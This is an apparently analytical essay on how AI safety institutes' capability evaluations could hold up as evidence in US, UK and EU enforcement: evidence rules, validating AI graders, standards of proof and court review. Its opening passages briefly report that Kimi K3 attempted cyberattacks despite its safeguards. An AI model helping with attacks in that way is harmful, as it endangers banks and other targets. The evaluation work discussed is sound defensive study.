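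Kimi K3 was far behind the leading models, but its single success should matter more to a bank supervisor than that gap. It shows that an ability AISI first saw in April, in a restricted model, could be available in a downloadable one by late July. Even perfect control over Mythos would therefore have given British banks only about three months to prepare. The institutes add that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

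The institutes also published the joint test quickly, on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before the company's deadline for releasing the weights. Neither institute could delay the release of the weights, but four days was long enough to warn likely victims. A regulator that receives its first technical briefing after the weights are online would not have those days to give warnings.

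### Who tests first

The Kimi K3 test shows that the two governments can work well together, but the June executive order puts American testing first. Under its voluntary scheme, a developer gives the US government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order does not mention Britain, but if AISI counts as one of these partners, it could receive a model up to a month after the US government does.

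A month matters because AISI depends on early access. If a developer plans to release a model 40 days after finishing it, and the US government uses its full 30, AISI has 10 days left. With so little time, AISI would be more likely to miss something the model can do. It also might not learn what the Americans had found, because their benchmarking is classified.

A reasonable argument for the American position is that the companies are American, and their government may want to repair its own systems before more people can use the model. But those 30 days protect Britain only if Washington passes on a warning. The developers could avoid much of the problem by giving both governments access at the same time, which the voluntary scheme cannot forbid. Whether they do depends on how much they want to please the White House.

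### Speed, independence and power

| Body | Speed | Independence | Power to compel evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | One week for the joint Kimi K3 test | Part of the Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House | None |
| AISI | One week for the same test | Part of a government department, with no regulatory role | None |
| FTC | Months: it confirmed subpoenas in October, in an investigation begun in the summer | The president appoints its commissioners | Yes, from companies in most of the economy |
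| California's attorney general | About four months from the Hugging Face attack to a lawsuit | Elected separately from the governor | Yes, by subpoena |
| British financial regulators | Can question firms at once, but an expert review takes longer | Make supervisory decisions separately from ministers | Yes, mainly from the firms they supervise |

The institutes are fast partly because they do not have to prove that anyone broke the law. The enforcers are slower for good reasons, but evidence can disappear while they prepare. They can reduce that risk by sending the company a letter telling it to preserve the tested model, its logs and the related emails. A lawyer can write this letter on the day an institute publishes a result, even if no one in the office understands the result yet.

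Closer links between institutes and enforcers might reduce AISI's access to models, because developers let it test them voluntarily and may not want every finding to go straight to someone who could fine them. This is a greater concern for raw logs and problems that a developer has shown AISI in confidence than for results AISI already publishes, since companies have kept cooperating despite some very unflattering ones. A sensible agreement could have AISI automatically send regulators its conclusions and test conditions, and leave the enforcer to use its own powers to get the rest from the company.

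AISI and the regulators could sign such an agreement without new legislation. It should name one person at each regulator to receive the findings, and require a short written reply saying what the regulator will do. The classified tests make this harder in the United States. For now, a state attorney general who wants a government's opinion of a new American model may have to rely on what the British government publishes.

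## Standards of proof, expert testimony and court review

A company that faces an order or a penalty can challenge the technical evidence in three ways. It can argue that the court should not hear the evidence (admissibility), that the evidence does not prove a violation (the standard of proof), or that the agency reasoned badly from it (judicial review). An evaluation can survive one challenge and fail another. A judge may let an evaluator testify and then find the testimony unconvincing, and an appeal court may uphold a decision that its own judges would not have made.

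The third argument is available only when a court is reviewing an agency's decision. When California's attorney general sues a company, the court decides the facts itself and does not defer to the attorney general's view. The FTC can either sue in court or hold its own hearing and issue an order, which the company can ask an appeals court to review.

The invented chatbot Corvid 3 illustrates how the tests differ. It tripled beginners' success at taking over accounts in an institute's simulated shop. Suppose the company had advertised that Corvid 3 "gives hackers no useful help", and a consumer agency wants to use the institute's study to show that this was false.

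### Getting an expert's opinion into court

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in American federal courts. The party that calls an expert must persuade the judge that four things are more likely than not: the expertise will help the judge or jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

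The current wording of Rule 702 dates from December 2023. Daniel Capra, reporter to the judiciary's evidence committee, recounts in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) that the amendment began with a 2016 phone call from Eric Lander, who helped lead PCAST's study of forensic science. Many judges had been admitting experts with thin data or badly applied methods and leaving the jury to spot the flaws. Capra also found that forensic experts had overstated their conclusions in about a quarter of the reported federal criminal cases. The committee rejected a ban on overstatement, partly because lawyers might then argue over individual adverbs, but it reworded the rule's fourth requirement so that judges would compare the expert's opinion with what the method can support.

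To judge whether a method is reliable, courts often start with four factors from the 1993 Supreme Court case *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*. The table applies these factors to the Corvid 3 study and to a second test, in which the institute sent the chatbot 1,000 requests for help with account theft and used another AI model, the grader, to mark each reply as harmful or harmless.

| Daubert factor | Study with 100 people | 1,000 replies marked by a grader |
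|---|---|---|
| Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so? | A repeat with new participants could contradict the result. A positive control would show whether the study can detect help that is known to exist. | Human experts can mark the same replies without seeing the grader's answers. |
| Peer review and publication | A journal may take longer than the model stays on sale, but specialists could review the design once for use in many studies. | Reviewers need the grader's exact version and instructions, because a small change to either can alter the marks. |
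| Error rate, and standards for carrying out the test | The confidence interval covers chance. Faults in the simulated shop need a separate check. | The institute needs the grader's rates of false alarms and misses on replies like these. |
| General acceptance among specialists | Scientists in many fields accept randomised comparisons. They may dispute whether the shop is realistic. | Testers often use AI graders, but know that a grader may favour certain styles or its own kind of answer. |

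Judges need not apply all of these factors. In *Kumho Tire* (1999), a case about an expert on tyre failure, the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges must check the reliability of technical experts as well as scientists, but may choose the factors that suit the subject. So a court could still admit an unpublished evaluation if the evaluator had measured how often the method goes wrong.

For a test with an AI grader, the error rate probably matters most. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 replies are truly harmful. If the grader catches 90% of those, it flags 36. If it also flags 5% of the 960 harmless replies, that adds 48. The institute would report that 8.4% of replies were harmful when the true figure was 4%, and more than half of the flagged replies would be innocent. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct the result:

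true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (8.4 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 4%

The correction depends on how precisely the institute measured the grader's error rates. If it had checked the grader on 100 harmless replies and found five false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 11%, and the company could argue that false alarms explain all 84 flags. With 1,000 harmless replies and 50 false alarms, the plausible range narrows to about 4% to 7%, and that argument is much weaker. Experts could instead read the 84 flagged replies. They might find only 36 harmful ones, but the agency could show each of those to a judge without relying on the grader.

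American courts usually exclude an out-of-court statement if a party offers it to prove that its contents are true, so an agency relying on an evaluator's written report will generally need a witness who ran the test. In civil cases, federal courts make an exception for findings from a legally authorised investigation by a public office. CAISI's reports might qualify, but AISI's are less certain to because it is a foreign body that tests models by agreement.

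State courts have their own rules. California judges, for instance, ask whether scientists in the field generally accept a new technique. For a novel evaluation, general acceptance could be harder to show than an error rate. The EU's courts generally let a party submit any relevant evidence, and the judges decide how far to trust it.

### The gap between the data and the opinion

The U.S. Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) shows how a good study can fail to support an expert's opinion. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed it on his exposure to chemicals called PCBs. His experts cited experiments in which infant mice developed cancer after researchers injected them with massive doses of concentrated PCBs. Joiner was an adult, the fluid he had worked with contained PCBs at a far lower concentration, and he had a different type of cancer.

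The experts also cited four studies of people. In the first, researchers found more lung cancer deaths than expected at an Italian factory but saw no grounds for blaming the exposure. The increase in the second study was not statistically significant. The third concerned mineral oil and did not mention PCBs. The people in the fourth had also swallowed toxic rice oil.

The trial judge excluded the experts' opinions, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision. It held that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the *ipse dixit* of the expert", meaning the expert's say-so. The judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

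Experts can easily make the same mistake with AI tests. A test in which a model with its safeguards off takes over an undefended simulated network is rather like a study of mice given massive doses. An expert who concludes from it that customers of the public version can take over hospital networks must explain the steps in between. The evaluator could supply part of that explanation by testing the public version, and a security specialist could compare the simulated network with real hospital networks.

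The Italian study also suggests that an agency's expert would need more evidence than an institute's report that it "cannot rule out" an ability. If the expert cites that report to show that the model has the ability, the company will point out that the institute itself did not claim this.

*Joiner* also established that appeal courts should overturn a judge's decision to admit or exclude expert testimony only for abuse of discretion. Two trial judges could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same AI evaluation, and both decisions could stand. An enforcer should not assume that other judges will admit a method just because one has.

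### Machine-generated evidence and Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to experts, including those who rely on AI tools. The law is less clear when no expert testifies. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who tells the court that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. No federal evidence rule squarely prevents this testimony.

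The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. If the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person, the party offering it would have to meet Rule 702's standards. The committee published the proposal in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026).

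Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. A trial lawyers' association feared that the rule would catch ordinary location data and surveillance footage, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Others worried that poorer litigants could not afford the experts. The Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed a future problem. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

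In May 2026 the committee prepared a narrower draft but did not send it out for comment. The draft covers only artificial intelligence, requires advance notice to the other side and normally requires an expert to explain the system (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). In exceptional cases a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee met again in Boston on 15 October (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The revised draft would need another round of public comment, so Rule 707 will not affect enforcers soon.

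Even if the committee revives proposed Rule 707, much of a capability evaluation would probably fall outside it. For example, a log of when a participant took over a simulated account records an event, not an opinion. A party offering the log has to show under Rule 901 that it is genuine. *Rethinking Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (Williams, 2026) explains that for a machine's output this can mean showing that the machine was reliable and correctly calibrated. An automated grader's marks are more likely to fall under Rule 707, because "This reply would help a thief" is an opinion that a court would want from an expert if a person gave it.

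The draft is still a useful guide to what a judge may ask about a grader. The questions in the committee's notes include whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find the result unreliable, but a party may overcome this by showing how the system was trained and that its error rate is low. No one can yet fully explain how a large language model reaches a particular mark, so an institute that uses an AI grader will depend on its validation study.

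*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a group that works on civil court rules, also raises the concern that evidence might pass the reliability test and still be hard to challenge at trial if there is no expert to cross-examine. An agency can avoid this by calling the evaluator as a witness, whatever the rule requires.

### Who can check the test

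A company will want to rerun the evaluator's test, and the evaluator may want to keep the questions secret. American courts have disagreed about a similar problem with TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA. Cen, Ismael and Zheng compare two of the cases in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*. In 2015 a California appeals court refused to give a defendant the program's source code, partly because published studies already described and tested the method. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court allowed access, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies.

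The New Jersey court had better grounds for concern. An audit of the code for FST, a similar program, had revealed that it was designed to leave out some of the less informative DNA data. Nobody could have learned this from the documentation, and experts later showed that the omission could overstate the likelihood of guilt.

In AI enforcement, an agency should not have to accept a developer's own safety tests without access to the model. The developer should likewise get access to the prompts, the logs and the grader before it has to accept an institute's result. Cen and colleagues argue that different kinds of access can often replace each other. For example, a court could let the developer's expert run the secret test in a secure room instead of ordering the institute to hand over the questions.

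Cen and colleagues also describe a circular problem for people who sue AI companies. Claimants must often show why they need access before they get it, but they cannot show this without access. A public enforcer with subpoena powers can get around this problem more easily than a private claimant.

### How convincing the evidence must be

Most American civil cases use the preponderance standard, which requires a party to show that a fact is more likely than not. Britain's civil courts call the same standard the balance of probabilities. Criminal prosecutors in both countries need much stronger evidence. The phrase "more likely than not" also appears in Rule 702, where it applies to the expert's reliability. A judge can therefore find that a study is probably reliable and still find that the company probably did not mislead anyone.

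The agency has to meet the standard of proof on every legal element, so in practice the outcome depends on its weakest one. If a case has four elements and the evidence makes each one 70% likely, the agency should win, although the chance that all four are true would be only 24% if they were independent. Courts accept this odd result because they decide each element separately.

A result can prove a claim on a preponderance of the evidence without being statistically significant. If the Corvid 3 study had found a difference of 12 percentage points, with a 95% range from −1 to 25, most researchers would have called it not significant. But if the agency knew nothing else, the result would still make it about 96% likely that the chatbot gave some help. The Supreme Court refused to require statistical significance in *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), where investors complained that a company had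 hidden reports of patients losing their sense of smell. Significance can still matter to admissibility, as *Joiner* shows. Also, "some help" may be too little to make the advertisement misleading.

When the European Commission fines a company in a competition case, the EU courts require evidence precise and consistent enough to support a firm conviction that the infringement took place, and give the company the benefit of any doubt. They would probably take a similar approach to fines under the AI Act, although no case has yet tested this. The Commission should therefore plan to meet a higher standard than showing that an infringement was more likely than not.

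### Proof for advertising claims

In advertising cases, the FTC can ask what evidence the company had for its claim. For health and safety claims it usually expects "competent and reliable scientific evidence", meaning tests or studies that qualified people have conducted and assessed objectively, using methods that experts in the field generally accept as accurate. This standard applies to the company's evidence, and the agency still has to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the company's support was inadequate.

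The amount of evidence required depends on the claim. The FTC considers the type of product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing it, and how much evidence experts would consider reasonable. In 2015 a federal appeals court agreed that POM Wonderful needed at least one randomised trial to advertise that its pomegranate products treated or prevented disease. It would not let the FTC demand two trials for every such claim, because that could suppress useful and truthful advertising.

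The FTC has applied a similar idea to AI. Its settlement with IntelliVision requires the company to have competent and reliable testing before making claims about the accuracy of its face-recognition software. The maker of Corvid 3 would have trouble meeting that standard if its only evidence for "no useful help" was a set of prompts the chatbot refused, since a persistent user may still get useful help.

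As with Pieces' accuracy figures, the agency would not have to prove the claim false. It would need expert testimony on what testing the claim required, and company files showing that nobody did that testing.

### Looser rules in agency hearings

Federal agencies that hold formal hearings can receive almost any relevant evidence and do not have to apply the jury-trial rules on hearsay and experts. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to rely on written reports from doctors who had not testified, where the person claiming benefits could have called them for questioning but did not. An FTC hearing officer could similarly consider an AISI report without having to apply Rule 702, the federal court rule on expert testimony, though the FTC's own rules exclude unreliable evidence.

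A report for a formal agency hearing should be as strong as one for court. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981) the Supreme Court held that agencies in formal hearings must decide on a preponderance of the evidence. A court may later read the whole file, and many of the Daubert questions will come up again as arguments about whether the agency should have believed the report.

The penalty an agency seeks can also determine where the case is heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that a person accused of securities fraud has a right to a jury if the SEC seeks civil penalties. The FTC generally has to go to court for penalties anyway. A finding that was acceptable in an agency hearing may therefore have to satisfy Rule 702 if the agency seeks civil penalties.

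### What American courts check

When a company challenges an order issued after a formal hearing, the court normally asks whether substantial evidence supports the agency's findings. Here that means evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate, a much less demanding standard than the same term sets in drug approval. If two credible experts disagreed about Corvid 3, the agency could usually believe either one, and the court would uphold its finding.

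Courts review many other agency decisions under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, which focuses on the agency's reasoning. The agency must consider the important aspects of the problem and explain how it got from the facts to its choice. In 1983 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration lost under this test, despite its technical skill and its own crash-test laboratory. It had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because it doubted that the belts most carmakers planned to use would save many lives, but it had not explained why it did not simply require airbags.

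Courts defer most to agencies when they make scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's decision to assume, for licensing purposes, that buried nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment. The commission had acknowledged that this was uncertain and explained why cautious assumptions elsewhere would offset the uncertainty. The Court upheld the decision and said that a court should be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise at the frontiers of science.

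A consumer agency such as the FTC could not count on the same treatment in court, because predicting whether a model will help someone make a pathogen is far from its field, while nuclear safety was the commission's own. The agency would be in a better position if it adopted a specialist institute's assessment, put that assessment in the file, and explained why it found it more persuasive than the company's. It should also admit what nobody knows, since the nuclear commission's candour about uncertainty helped it in court.

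For forty years, under a case called *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide the meaning themselves. Courts still review an agency's findings of fact and policy choices deferentially, and Congress can still give an agency discretion by statute. In 2025, in a case about a railway in Utah, the Court repeated that judges should defer strongly to agencies' scientific and predictive judgements.

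An enforcer's decision should therefore separate questions of fact from questions of law. Whether beginners do better with Corvid 3 is a question of fact, on which courts give the agency some leeway. Whether that counts as "substantial injury" under the FTC Act is at least partly a question of law, and the court may disagree with the agency however good the study was. State courts have their own approach, and *Loper Bright* does not bind them when they interpret state laws such as SB 53.

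British judges also give regulators leeway on technical matters. In *R (Mott) v Environment Agency* (2016), a fisherman challenged limits on his salmon catch, and the Court of Appeal held that the trial judge had been too ready to call the agency's scientific reasoning irrational. The fisherman still won on grounds of fairness, because the limits had made his fishing right almost worthless and he had received no compensation.

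### What European courts expect of scientific reasoning

The EU's courts likewise avoid redoing scientific assessments, but they check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion. Three disputes about other products show how the courts could apply these checks under the AI Act.

In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the drug company challenged a ban on using an antibiotic to make farm animals grow faster. The Council of the EU feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. A scientific committee had advised that the available evidence did not show an immediate risk. The court ruled that the Council could depart from this opinion, but only for reasons whose scientific level was at least comparable to that of the opinion. The Council had relied on other expert reports and on parts of the committee's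 analysis, and the court upheld the ban.

The same rule would probably apply if the Commission ordered a company to restrict a model against the advice of the Commission's own scientific panel. The Commission would need access to expertise to justify the order, because it would have to rely on other experts or give a detailed technical criticism of the panel's reasoning. It would not be enough for an official to write that the Commission took a more cautious view of the test.

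*Artegodan* (2002) concerned slimming drugs that had been on sale for years. The Commission withdrew them after its advisers decided that such drugs had to work over the long term. The court annulled the withdrawal, mainly because the Commission lacked the power to order it. It also examined the scientific opinions and said that they must show a comprehensible link between the findings and the conclusion. The experts had adopted a stricter criterion since an earlier favourable review, although the relevant evidence about the drugs had not changed. An AI enforcer that tightens a capability threshold should explain what new evidence justifies the change, particularly if the same model passed the old threshold.

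The most recent warning is the case of titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint. In 2019 the Commission classified certain powder forms as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled, following an opinion from the risk assessment committee of the European Chemicals Agency. The committee relied heavily on a study in which rats breathed in the powder and developed tumours. It had to decide whether the tumours were evidence about titanium dioxide itself or whether too much dust had built up in the rats' lungs for the result to be informative.

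To estimate how full the lungs were, the committee divided the mass of the dust by the density of single particles. But the particles form clumps with gaps between them, so the same mass takes up more space. If the clumps were half as dense as the particles, the dust would fill twice the volume. The lungs may therefore have been far more overloaded than the committee calculated.

In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification. Advocate General Ćapeta, an adviser to the Court of Justice, thought the General Court had gone too far into the science, but the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 1 August 2025. It agreed that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors when it assessed the study, though neither court found that titanium dioxide was safe.

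The company in an AI case would look for an equivalent of the density figure. In AISI's Zero Energy test, the router error would be an obvious choice. AISI disclosed it and limited its claim accordingly, so a court could see that the evaluators had considered it. An agency that repeated the headline result without mentioning the error would find its decision much harder to defend. The titanium dioxide dispute took almost six years from classification to final judgment, and few AI models remain on sale that long.

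### Are these standards too strict for preventing harm?

Courts developed most of these standards to settle disputes about past events, but a regulator trying to prevent a disaster has to act on a forecast and may never find out whether it was right. Those who want a lower standard argue that preponderance treats restricting a safe model and failing to restrict a dangerous one as equally bad mistakes. If a restriction would cost $50 million and prevent a $10 billion disaster, it is worthwhile on average once the chance of disaster exceeds 0.5%, so they consider it reckless to wait for 51%.

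Justice Stevens wrote in his partial dissent in *Joiner* that Joiner's experts had weighed all the evidence together and had not claimed that any one study proved their case. The Environmental Protection Agency assesses risks the same way, though with a somewhat different threshold from a trial's. The trial judge, however, had taken the studies one at a time and found each insufficient. An enforcer of AI rules might also have a benchmark, a red-team result and an incident report that are individually weak but fairly convincing together.

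Justice Breyer, however, warned in the same case that courts need to make sure liability removes only the right substances from the market. Useful products can look frightening, and an agency without specialists may be especially likely to overreact. The expected-cost calculation also depends on the 0.5%. With no past disasters to count, an official can choose almost any small probability, and a large enough imagined harm will then justify almost any restriction.

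Some of this disagreement disappears once the agency says exactly what it has to prove. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a strict limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, in American workplaces. The leading opinion required the regulator to show first that it was more likely than not that a significant risk existed, but the risk itself could be far below 50%. It suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could well be significant, while one in a billion clearly would not be. Four years earlier, an appeals court had upheld limits on lead in petrol under a law meant to prevent harm, and said it would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect".

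Whether an enforcer can use this reasoning in an AI case depends on the statute. SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material risk", so the attorney general would have to prove that the risk existed, not that a catastrophe was probable. The FTC Act is less helpful because it covers practices that are "likely to cause" substantial injury. In a data-security case against LabMD, the FTC argued that a low chance of a large harm could qualify. When a federal appeals court put the FTC's order on hold in 2016, it doubted that "likely" could include something with a low likelihood. Since *Loper Bright*, courts need not accept the FTC's reading of that word.

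A lower standard of proof is easiest to defend for temporary, reversible measures, such as a two-week pause while evaluators test the public version of a model. If the agency is wrong, the company loses two weeks of sales. A large fine or permanent ban does more damage if it is mistaken, and there is little benefit in imposing it quickly, so there is less reason to relax the standard. Legislators could write this difference into the law. Otherwise, an enforcer that acts early on weak evidence is asking a judge to accept a lower standard than the statute sets.

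### One report at each stage

The table follows the Corvid 3 report from the first inquiry to the courts. The European row assumes that the Commission used a similar evaluation to restrict a model.

| Stage | What the decision-maker asks | What the report would need |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena or information request | Is there good reason to ask for the company's records? | The result, the model version and the dates when customers could use it |
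| US agency hearing | Is the evidence relevant and reliable enough to consider? | The full method and logs, and an author who can answer the company's questions |
| US federal trial: admissibility | Does the expert's opinion follow reliably from the data? | Error rates, including the grader's, and a conclusion that goes no further than the tests |
| US federal trial: proof | Is each legal element more likely than not? | The size of the effect and its range, alongside other evidence of what the company advertised and to whom |
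| US court review | Could a reasonable agency have reached this decision, and did it explain why? | Known faults, contrary results and the evaluator's answers to them, all in the agency's file |
| EU court review | Did the experts consider every relevant factor, and is the link to the conclusion comprehensible? | The reason for each important assumption, and a scientific answer to any expert opinion that disagrees |
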